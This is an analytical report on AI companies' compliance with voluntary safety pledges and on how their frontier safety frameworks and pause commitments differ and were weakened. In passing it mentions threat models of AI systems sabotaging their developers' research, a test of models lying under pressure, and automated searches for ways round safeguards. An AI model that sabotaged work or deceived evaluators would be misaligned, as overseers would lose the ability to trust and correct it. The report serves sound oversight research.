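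Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that undermined the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

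Companies' own accounts of their compliance were sometimes more favourable than the scores. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and required information sharing to go beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues singled out Anthropic for praise because it keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done about them, but they added that the page does not prove that Anthropic met their standard.

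In an earlier, less formal check in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and reporting by outsiders. The two checks agree fairly well except on red-teaming, where the companies said they were active but the larger group scored later earned only 35 per cent of the points.

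### Points for commitments that did not apply

Watermarking has by far the highest score, but 32 of its 59 points went to eight companies that had no flagship model that produced sound or images. Wang and colleagues gave all four points to each of these companies, which were Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The other eight companies, whose models did produce sound or images, scored about 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Only Apple got no points, because it had said it would label AI-generated images but had not shown that it was doing so.

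Palantir also received all three points for protecting model weights because it did not appear to develop frontier models. Half of its 14 points therefore came from commitments that required no action from it.

These points are partly defensible, since a company that makes no images has not broken a promise to watermark them. But it has not done anything to keep the promise either, and a reader who sees 92 per cent will probably assume that watermarking is widespread. Leaving out commitments that did not apply at all would avoid the problem. Companies would then have earned 221 of 445 possible points, or just under 50 per cent. Forum members would have earned about 74 per cent and the other companies about 34 per cent, because most of the points for commitments that did not apply went to companies outside the forum. Inflection's score would fall from 37 to 27 per cent.

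### Why the published figures disagree

People may correctly quote different averages from this study by Wang and colleagues, because the figure varies between versions. The average is 52 per cent in the abstract of the full paper, 53 per cent in the online summary of the September 2025 revision, and 54 per cent in the abstract of the conference version. The results sections of the full paper and the conference version both give 53.3 per cent.

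Most of the discrepancy comes from four points. The table of individual scores adds up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3 per cent. In the table, Palantir has 47 per cent and Scale AI has 40 per cent, but in the text both have 36.7 per cent. The company scores in the text average 52.5 per cent, equivalent to 252 points. Three of the four missing points are for Palantir's protection of model weights. The fourth is for Scale AI's sharing of information with other companies. The table includes that point, but according to the detailed notes Scale AI did not earn it. Neither set of scores averages 54 per cent.

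The score for the security of model weights is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. The difference comes from the same three Palantir points. The companies earned 8 of 48 points without them and 11 of 48 with them. According to the text, eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero and none received full marks, which is consistent only with the 17 per cent figure. That figure is also more useful, because Palantir's points do not measure how well any company guards a model.

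The table of scores by commitment includes another average, 49 per cent, which weights the eight commitments equally. The 53 per cent figure weights each indicator equally, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as bug bounties, with two. Since neither method is wrong, the study can't support a more precise overall average than "about half".

### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

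The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework should be easier to check, because each company promised a public document. METR lists twelve signatories that have published one and six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It places IBM and Samsung, which have only partial documents, in neither group.

Two other publications from late 2025 also put the total at twelve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found twelve frameworks to assess and concluded that many of the promises in them were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to publish, including all three Chinese ones, so its count of failures includes IBM and Samsung.

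Ten of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 have published frameworks. The other two of the twelve published frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which signed later, as did 01.AI and MiniMax, which have not published. These four joined only three days before the deadline of 10 February 2025, so the original sixteen are the fairer group for judging punctuality.

An earlier METR list, from around the deadline, had eleven published policies. Nvidia had not yet published one, and xAI had produced only a draft. Excluding that draft, nine of the original sixteen signatories had a framework.

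The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the sixteen original signatories on how well they had carried out the whole promise, including the parts about thresholds for intolerable risk. The Midas Project (2025) announced nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component, which implies that six had. The ten included Mistral, which had published no framework, and Meta and xAI, which had each published something. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades reflect both whether a policy existed and how good the group thought it was, so they measure compliance less well than the count of companies that fell short.

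The counting rule therefore matters a great deal:

| What counts as keeping the promise | Companies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly fulfilling every component, original signatories, February 2025 | 6 of 16 | 38% |
| Publishing a framework, excluding xAI's draft, original signatories, early 2025 | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Publishing a framework, all signatories, December 2025 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Publishing a framework, original signatories, December 2025 | 10 of 16 | 63% |
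| As for all signatories, but accepting Samsung's document | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| As for all signatories, but accepting Samsung's and IBM's documents | 14 of 20 | 70% |

The best single estimate is that 12 of 20 companies published what they promised. METR's descriptions of the Samsung and IBM documents suggest that neither sets the risk thresholds the Seoul text requires. The Midas Project's stricter test is closer to what the companies promised, but it depends more on the grader's judgement and describes the position in February 2025.

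Companies that had also signed the White House commitments were more likely to publish frameworks. Eight of the ten that signed both pledges have done so (IBM and Inflection have not), compared with four of the ten that signed only at Seoul. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum that Wang and colleagues scored have also published frameworks. Companies that document their conduct well under one pledge thus tend to do so under the other, which is consistent with a selection effect.

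### The position in late 2026

METR's count is now a year old, and later evidence concerns the content of the frameworks more than their number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. All five were already among METR's twelve, so their updates do not raise the rate. Unless a company has withdrawn its framework, the rate in late 2026 is at least 60 per cent, and each additional company that publishes one would raise it by five percentage points. Laws that require such documents make it harder to attribute new ones to the Seoul promise.

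The institute's index is more recent than the other scorings, but it grades companies on the institute's own criteria, not on compliance with a government-brokered pledge. Axios reported that Anthropic came first in July 2026 with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek failed. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul pledge, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek had signed neither that nor the White House pledge, so a failing grade does not amount to a broken promise. No later scoring of the White House commitments appears to exist, and the Joint Commitment of September 2026 is too recent to have much of a record.

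### Missed deadlines and late safety reports

xAI missed a date that it had set for itself. The draft framework it published in February 2025 said that a revised version would follow within three months. The company let that deadline pass in May and published the finished policy in August. A count made in June would have had to treat xAI either as a company with a framework or as one that had missed two deadlines, and both descriptions would have been accurate.

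Several companies have also released models before publishing safety reports on them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, in early February 2025 and published the safety report late that month. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

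It is not entirely clear whether these companies broke their commitments. The White House commitments call for a report on every significant new model within scope, but they don't set a deadline. The July 2023 text, which OpenAI signed, covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 may meet its literal terms. Google has a weaker case because it introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most intelligent model, and the commitment makes no exception for public releases labeled experimental. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but the Seoul text lists public reporting among the practices that signatories will follow.

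A late report is less useful than a punctual one, since people have been using the model for weeks without it. Neither of the main counts separates the two. Wang and colleagues examined one flagship model per company on a single date, so a report that appeared a month after launch earned the same point as one published on launch day. They would also have missed a company that documented its flagship but released other models without reports. METR's list likewise gives xAI, which finished its framework after the Paris summit, the same credit as companies that had finished theirs by then.

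## How the companies' own safety rules differ

A count of published frameworks does not distinguish rules that would stop a launch from rules that only describe good intentions. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI cover several of the same risks, chiefly that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. They differ more in what the company must do after a dangerous test result and in who can overrule the people running it.

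### The five frameworks side by side

The documents vary widely in age. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its ninth version in under three years. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it was preparing another, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and xAI published its finished one in August 2025. Both companies have since published fuller documents. The table describes the versions with the dates shown.

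| Company | What triggers action | What must then happen | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; scope for sabotage by AI; automated AI research | The company's planned safeguards, described in public risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval is needed in some cases | Outside reviewers in some cases; a yearly outside review of procedure |
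| OpenAI (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The board | Mostly internal groups, with some outside evaluation |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | A written safety case, which internal reviewers must accept before release | Internal governance bodies | Unclear | No independent audit |
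| Meta (February 2025) | Significant help with a catastrophic hacking or weapons scenario | No release and, at the highest level, no further development | Senior managers | No separate body named | No audit mechanism |
| xAI (August 2025) | Too many answers to dangerous requests, or too many lies in a test | Unclear | A member of staff responsible for each risk | No separate body named | Mainly xAI |

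### What triggers action

OpenAI's policy has a threshold for hacking and Anthropic's does not, so the two would treat the same model differently. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

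The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and that Anthropic responded by delaying the model. But an inspector who checked Anthropic only against its published thresholds would have found no rule on hacking.

xAI's 2025 framework is unusual in having numbers. The company aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information, and to lie less than half the time in a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. An outsider could in principle repeat both measurements. They measure how well a model behaves, though, and a model that refuses 96 per cent of dangerous requests may still be very dangerous to anyone who gets past the refusals. The Future of Life Institute adds that no procedure at xAI connects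 a breached threshold to a decision about release, which makes the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Anthropic describes most of its thresholds in words. One covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Another covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded weapons team would otherwise need to recruit. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage the work of a company or government.

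The most complicated threshold concerns automated AI research. A company can meet it in two ways. The first is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' normal progress in one. For example, if developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled in speed when it gains that much in one year. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

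Anthropic has changed this definition twice since February 2026. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it is much faster than it would have been without AI. When it published the change, Anthropic argued that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend does not show. The change nonetheless made the threshold harder to reach.

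Even people with privileged access have struggled to say whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

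On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told American financial regulators that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

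### What a dangerous result obliges a company to do

Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ most on automated research. At that threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, test its models' tendencies systematically, and get better at breaking its own safeguards. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, whereas earlier versions of its policy promised adequate safeguards whatever competitors did.

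The plans appear in more detail in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders in its bug bounty programmes between April and September. The goal covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison covered only biological ones, so this work does not fully satisfy the broader plan in the policy. Anthropic also set the goal itself and judged whether it had been met.

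In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI welcomes the roadmap and the risk reports because they reveal more than before, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without publishing similar reports.

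OpenAI's framework ties its thresholds to duties more directly. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't say how confident the company must be that they work. Without a stated confidence level, OpenAI decides case by case what counts as adequate, and outsiders can confirm that safeguards exist but not that they meet the rule.

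OpenAI's practice has also moved ahead of its published framework. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards throughout training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to release. OpenAI had also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. A comparison based only on the 2025 framework would miss these changes, although a company can drop an internal practice more quietly than a published rule.

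Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also requires one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's first framework instead ruled out releasing a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and called for development to stop if a model would uniquely enable one and the company could not reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta's newer framework also covers loss of control over AI, but Meta has since weakened its promise to stop development.

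### Who decides and who checks

At all five companies, managers normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. If their case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the decision.

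OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can reject its advice, although the board can reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the group. The institute has a more basic complaint about Google DeepMind, which is that it remains unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

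Anthropic's rules on outside checks are the most detailed, but they leave the company a lot of control. It must obtain a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the published version omits information an outside researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each declare that too much has been removed, and the trust can request a review in other cases. The trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. At least 200 employees also see the complete report, so managers would find it hard to hide a serious omission from staff.

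The policy also calls for an outside body to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own main procedures. This is much closer to a compliance audit than to a review of whether its models are safe. In an earlier check, which Anthropic did itself, it found that it had fallen short in several ways during the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. It replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, although the wording was ambiguous. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin.

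Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed safety margin. Both changes were defensible, since rushed tests can be poor and nobody could measure the margin reliably. But a company that responds to a broken rule by relaxing it will have a better compliance record the following year even if its conduct stays the same. Anyone tracking compliance over time therefore needs to score companies against the old versions of the rules as well.

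Some companies now have a second document, written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The document says that the older Preparedness Framework will continue to govern practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also covers legal requirements in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its voluntary policy and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. If he is right, a regulator could find Anthropic fully compliant without checking some of its most important promises.

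### SaferAI's assessment of twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed comparison of what the frameworks contain. For its December 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored twelve companies on each one. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

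Anthropic's score of 34 per cent means that its document contained about a third of what the assessors were looking for, with some criteria counting for more than others. The score does not measure how many of its promises Anthropic kept. Cohere could have carried out its whole framework and still scored 8 per cent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement.

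They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, which is the score an imaginary company would get if it matched the highest score among the twelve companies on every criterion. On having a senior executive responsible for risk, for example, Anthropic scored 75 per cent, three others scored 25 per cent and the rest scored nothing, so the imaginary company gets 75 per cent, while the median company gets zero.

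| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks (decisions and oversight) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The four ceilings average 53.75 per cent, which suggests that each part counts for a quarter of the total. Governance has the largest gap, at 55 percentage points. Companies could probably close much of it, because appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors requires no scientific discovery, and other industries have done both for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis may be harder to improve, since even the best available practices earn 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept.

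The peer ceiling shows that at least one developer has been willing to write down each of these practices. It doesn't show that one company could afford all of them, or that they would work well together. It is probably also a little too high, because scoring that involves judgement is sometimes too generous, and taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion tends to select the generous ones. Even so, the gap between 18 and 54 per cent is too large for this to explain away, and it weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a better framework.

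These scores describe the frameworks as they stood before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the 34 per cent does not apply to its current policy. Some of the changes, such as the larger role for outside reviewers, would probably have raised the score. The new distinction between company plans and industry recommendations might have lowered it, because Stelling and colleagues object to wording that lets companies decide later, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

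### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, in which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

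| Company | Score | Grade | Previous grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F |

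The numerical scores are more informative than the letter grades. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers broadly agreed about OpenAI or a few harsh grades pulled its average down. The larger gaps, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Meta, are safer to rely on.

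No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The institute's own outlook matters most in this area, because a reviewer who doubts that such systems are close would probably care less about missing plans. The institute publishes the index twice a year, and the July edition appears to be the latest. It came out too early to cover Anthropic's July revision or OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident.

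Only a few of the 37 indicators concern promises that companies made to governments, such as the Seoul commitments. Two others give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company that never promised to do either breaks no commitment by declining, so a low grade, like a low score from SaferAI, does not establish non-compliance.

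The two assessments are also not fully independent, because the institute divides safety frameworks into the same four parts as SaferAI. Their agreement in ranking Anthropic first therefore partly reflects a shared idea of what a good framework contains.

Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies that release their models openly is partly justified. One indicator measures how well a company protects its safeguards against fine-tuning, or further training, and anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it. But Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Releasing models openly also does not prevent a company from publishing a whistleblower policy or a safety framework. Mistral promised a safety framework at Seoul and has not produced one.

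### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies could reduce the differences between their frameworks by agreeing on common rules, most obviously through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

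The Forum brings its members together, but it does not publish grades of them or send inspectors to check whether they follow their own policies. Stelling and colleagues list it among the organisations that have described what the frameworks have in common without scoring them. Its members still disagree about basic matters, such as whether hacking should have its own threshold.

The four Forum members in the AI Safety Index received between B- and C- for their frameworks, while none of the other five companies got higher than a D. As with the White House scores, this gap may reflect which companies join more than what membership does for them. The Forum's guidance could have helped its members write better frameworks, but three of the four had published one before the Seoul deadline or had begun to do so when most non-members had nothing.

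### Chinese companies' commitments and legal duties

Chinese developers have also made safety commitments, mostly domestic ones. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support research on frontier risks. These commitments resemble the White House ones more than the Seoul ones because they do not require each company to publish the point at which it would stop.

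None of the three Chinese signatories at Seoul published a framework, but this means less than it would for an American company, because Chinese companies already face binding rules. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, which the White House signatories only promised to work towards. The 2023 rules mainly govern the content a service provides to the public, and they exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. They therefore don't cover some of the dangers that worry Anthropic and Google DeepMind most, such as an AI system that sabotages research inside the company that built it.

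The Future of Life Institute found it hard to grade companies in this position. It says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety, and one reviewer called leaving existential safety to government guidance "complete passivity". DeepSeek operates under the same laws, and none of the three companies had published a safety framework, yet DeepSeek received an F for its framework and the other two received a D-. The reviewers must have based this difference on other evidence, so these grades are a poor guide to how Chinese law compares with American self-regulation.

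## Whether commitments hold when keeping them is costly

While its models are too weak to trigger a pause, a company loses nothing by promising one. The pause commitment that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made at Seoul in 2024 had no exception for what competitors might do. By 2026 some of their models were close to the companies' own risk thresholds, so the companies had begun to have something to lose by keeping the promise. Companies have since rewritten it, but some have also held back models at a real loss to themselves, often when no written rule clearly required it.

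### How the pause commitments changed

| Company | Earlier promise | Later text | Role of competitors in the later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind (September 2023) | Delay in two situations only (February 2026) | Their conduct decides whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |
| OpenAI | Limits on development as well as release (December 2023) | Halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards (April 2025) | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
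| Google DeepMind | No clause on competitors (version 2.0) | A looser test for release (version 3.0, September 2025) | The company may weigh a model's risk against the risk from rivals' models |
| Meta | Stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if the risk cannot be reduced (February 2025) | A weaker promise, according to the Future of Life Institute | Unclear |

Anthropic's first policy had the plainest wording. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

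That May 2025 version also narrowed the security standard for models that might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had previously exempted itself only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that dangerous users were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model. It put the standard into force the same month, so an inspector checking its compliance would have used the narrower version.

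The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

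Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless competitor, the situation it says it rewrote the policy to prepare for. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since both duties require clear or strong evidence about other companies, this uncertainty would usually leave Anthropic free to continue. The company has told financial regulators that it has met the threshold, so whether it has a duty to delay may now depend on its opinion of its competitors.

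Anthropic softened the change slightly in later versions. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and by July it stated in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises did not cover. The July wording gives some indication of the company's intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply fully with the policy.

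OpenAI kept more of its original promise. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it undertook to determine "when and how it is safe to proceed" with both development and release. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reaches a Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let work resume once the company had written the standard. But the framework elsewhere requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development.

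The 2025 version also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" in response to such a release. The conditions make the clause narrower than the quote suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

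Google DeepMind made a similar change with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework and found that version 3.0 added a provision letting the company justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Google DeepMind also made one threshold for automated AI research vaguer. The threshold used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Outsiders cannot easily tell when a model has crossed a vaguer threshold, which weakens any promise attached to it.

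Stelling and colleagues found the same drift at xAI, which replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. They contrast both companies with Anthropic, which explained its rewrite at length. They caution that a company can simplify its public documents while tightening its internal practice.

The Future of Life Institute counts all four companies in the table as having "weakened or voided" their pause pledges, and its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost". The evidence is strongest for Anthropic. OpenAI weakened its pledge but did not void it, because it kept its duty to halt development. For Meta, the finding rests on the reviewers' judgement. The institute's recommendations partly reflect these differences, since it asks only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat from pause commitments.

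### Why companies tied their promises to competitors

Anthropic gave the fullest reasons for its change. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops alone may make things worse. Developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

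Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertain evidence of a crossing was a weak argument for action, and the political climate had also turned against regulation.

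A company acting alone may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models need. Anthropic cites a RAND report's conclusion that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until such security existed might have had to pause for years.

These are serious arguments, but any developer could use the first, and a promise that lapses when rivals go ahead stops binding the developer just when competition makes it valuable. Anthropic gave up the promise because of a forecast about its competitors, and acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

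Clauses about competitors can also lower standards across an industry. Suppose a careful company blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to misuse its model, and a rival releases a similar model that blocks 60. A clause like OpenAI's would allow the careful company to drop to 70, still above its rival, if it judged that the overall risk would barely rise. If other companies did the same, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

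An agreement among all the leading developers would remove the problem, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said they support being able to slow down or pause together. But the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals depend on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None of the three has offered to stop first, and the proposals do not specify what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

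### Rewriting a promise before breaking it

Most compliance scores record only breaches, so a company can avoid a lower score by rewriting or deleting a promise before acting against it. If a company has made ten promises and breaks the one that is hard to keep, it scores 90 per cent. If it deletes that promise first, it scores 100 per cent, because it has kept all nine that remain.

Anthropic rewrote its policy before the old version's most demanding duties applied. Two weeks before the rewrite, on 10 February 2026, it had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated research, though it admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before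 its models reached the higher levels.

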